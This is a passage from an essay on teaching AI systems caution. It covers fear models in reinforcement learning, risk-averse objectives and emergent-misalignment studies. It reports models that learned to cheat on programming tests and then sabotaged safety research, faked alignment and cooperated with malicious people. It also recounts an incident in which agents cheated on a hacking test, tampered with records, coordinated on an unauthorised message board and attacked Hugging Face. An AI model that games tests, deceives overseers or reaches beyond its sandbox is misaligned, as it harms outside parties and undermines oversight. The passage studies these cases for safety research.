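where F is the predicted chance of catastrophe and λ is a number the engineer chooses. In the hill game λ was 40, so a 10% chance of falling cost 4 points, while the most a player could earn in a turn was 1. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling off the hill within 14 games.

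An agent that learns to fear dangerous situations need not become timid elsewhere. Lipton and colleagues proved that if the best policy enters dangerous situations with a probability of at most ε, an accurate fear model reduces the average reward by at most λε, where λ is the weight of the fear penalty. If λ is 40 and ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the pole runs that went badly, the fear model raised the alarm only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave intermediate chances of catastrophe, between 10% and 50%. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent learned more when it could tell mild danger from certain danger. This gives some support to graded signals, but the signal here reflected how likely the catastrophe was, not how bad it would be.

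The fear model also spreads caution only to the moments before a disaster, and the agent has to experience the disaster first. That is acceptable when the disaster is a lost life in an Atari game. Even there, in one of the three games tested, agents with a fear model scored more points than ordinary ones but died about as often. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) extends the idea by giving agents a memory of earlier encounters, which they use to estimate how afraid to be.

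Language models may lose lessons in a similar way. When all eight attempts at a question avoid a mistake, GRPO makes no update, so the lesson isn't reinforced while training on other subjects keeps changing the model. There is some evidence that later training weakens earlier lessons. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites an experiment in which Korbak and colleagues tried to instil good behaviour in models before post-training and found that the effects often didn't survive it.

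### Weighting the worst outcomes

Another way to make a system careful is to change what it tries to maximise. Reinforcement learning normally aims for the highest average reward, and a high average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a reckless policy earns 10 points on 99% of attempts and loses 500 on the other 1%, while a cautious policy always earns 4. Researchers have proposed several other objectives, most of which Lipton and colleagues review:

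| Objective | Reckless policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 4.9 | 4 |
| Best worst case | −500 | 4 |
| Lowest chance of losing more than 100 | 1% | 0% |
| Highest average over the worst 5% of attempts | −92 | 4 |

Only the ordinary average favours the reckless policy.

The average over the worst 5% of attempts, known as conditional value at risk, takes account of both how likely a loss is and how large. The alternatives all have faults. A system that looks only at the worst case treats a one-in-a-billion accident like a certain one, so it might never light the stove. One that minimises the chance of losing more than 100 points treats a loss of 101 the same as a loss of a million. Some researchers penalise policies whose results vary a lot, but this penalises unusually good results as well as bad ones. A policy that earns 4 points on 99% of attempts and 514 on the rest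 varies exactly as much as the reckless one, though it never does worse than the cautious one.

All of these go beyond calibrated caution. If the accident does no harm beyond the loss of 500 points, the reckless policy is better on average and would be the right choice under the caution threshold. A risk-averse objective makes more sense if the developer suspects that the reward understates the harm, or if one accident would prevent the system from achieving anything else.

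No objective can give weight to a loss that hasn't appeared in training. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts will probably contain none, and even the worst 5% will look harmless. People who clicked a button a few times and never saw the large loss also couldn't learn from it.

### Small errors that spread

Language models apply lessons much more widely than these agents do, though the best-known examples are of bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

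Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Even an affected model gives misaligned answers only some of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 they had fixed in advance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

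Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. They asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reward alone, by training a reasoning model with a grader that favoured inaccurate answers. Because a reward contains no description of malice, they suggest that the training drew on something already in the model.

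One explanation is that a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Further training on bad advice makes the model more likely to give such advice, and training can do this by making the model more likely to imitate characters who would give it. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model may start doing them too.

There is good evidence for this. Wang and colleagues separated the model's internal activity into features and found one that responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. They then searched a million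 web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking the relevant internal activity during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

How much harm the training examples could do seems to matter surprisingly little. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular but harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not.

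Good lessons can also carry over to unrelated areas. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on correct examples. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though it had nothing to do with code. But the model retrained on health advice kept some of its original bad habit, and was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

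These experiments are the best evidence that anything like premise 4 is true of language models, because a few small corrections in one field changed behaviour in others. They have two weaknesses as evidence about caution. The corrections restored the model's earlier behaviour, which is probably easier than teaching it new behaviour. The experiments also measured malice rather than carelessness, and a model can be careless without being malicious.

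### How framing changes the lesson

In a further test that helps explain what carries over, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a computer security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Code written for a student who asked to see security flaws doesn't suggest that its author is malicious.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues turned this into a general method. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often wrote in capitals.

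They think that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. This fits next-word prediction, in which the push towards the correct word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. At a probability of 1%, the push towards a Spanish word is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the push is only 0.05, so there is little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Similarly, telling a model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" reduced the misalignment it learned from insecure code. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that instructions work better the more strongly they bring out the unwanted behaviour.

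In November 2025, Anthropic studied a more realistic case, described by Jose and Stastny. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and some then cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not go on to do these worse things.

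Bad behaviour learned from a small offence, such as cheating on a programming test, can carry over to larger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which models trained on examples of low-stakes cheating found new ways to cheat elsewhere. The spread may be narrower in some settings. Wang and colleagues found that a model which had learned to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but gave no malicious answers on their main test.

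Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which an honest solution would fail. Afterwards they checked, among other things, whether the model would frame a colleague for misconduct when this would increase its own influence. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those told that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that never cheated. Telling models that cheating is acceptable is not a fully established remedy, since Golechha and colleagues also replicated the experiment and found no measurable benefit from it.

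They also tried to teach the model this more favourable view of cheating in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that describe cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then expressed this view when asked and kept to it under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others.

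This result matters for the hope that language models can learn judgement by reading about other people's mistakes. A model can answer questions about a lesson correctly without the lesson affecting what it learns next. However, the result concerns only one model and one belief, and the documents had to overcome the model's existing association between cheating and bad character. When Jose and Stastny used documents to create a new association, between cheating and certain ethical views, the model's later behaviour did follow it.

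Changing the framing can also make a model learn to cheat faster, and it doesn't completely remove the unwanted behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that some later instructions, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports better results when a small part of the training data shows only the desired behaviour, but the models would still misbehave if explicitly asked to.

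The size of the penalty is therefore only part of the problem for a developer who wants a model to learn general care from small mistakes. The same act can teach a model different things depending on what the act suggests about whoever did it. Training on an example of carelessness might make a model more careless in general, and an example of someone stopping to check might make it more careful, though none of these studies tested this.

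### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were supposed to be working in isolation on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what happened, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

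According to Greenblatt (2026), agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with records. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and some coordinated the attack there.

These agents kept going from the first cheat to the attack on another company, which suggests that small failures did not make them careful. When the scoring program got in their way, they worked on getting round it. But they may never have received the kind of correction that premise 4 requires. An agent whose cheat is rejected learns that the cheat didn't work, which is a reason to look for a better one, but it doesn't learn that cheating was wrong.

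At least one agent showed caution. In a passage from the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, it noticed that another agent had probably uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, called this malicious and refused to take part. One refusal among so many agents is hardly reassuring, but it shows that an agent in this situation could recognise what was happening, which makes it harder to argue that the others had no way of knowing better.

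Nobody has yet shown where the behaviour came from. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks whether investigators can trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it. If the agents learned to cheat because earlier training rewarded small acts of cheating, the attack would resemble Anthropic's experiment on a much larger scale. Otherwise, they may have worked out the whole plan from their instructions and the task.

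The attack isn't a clean test of gradual deployment either. OpenAI described the lessons from its long-running model a week after the attack ended, and the dates alone don't show whether it had applied them to these agents. But the attack does reveal a weakness in the argument, which is that developers who rely on small ρ need to be right about what their systems can reach. A test inside a closed system looks like a low-stakes setting, where failures do little harm and developers can learn from them. The stakes were no longer low once the agents reached another company's computers, after working towards this for days.

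People may learn more from the attack than the agents did. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. Whether it works as a warning depends on how well people study it, as BP's uninvestigated near misses at Texas City show. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. One reader on LessWrong still objected to the company's restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access and independence that transport accident investigators have.

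METR acknowledges that fully investigating an incident like this could take weeks or months. If a developer keeps training and running similar agents during that time, k in Christiano's formula becomes very large, because the developer doesn't yet know what to correct.
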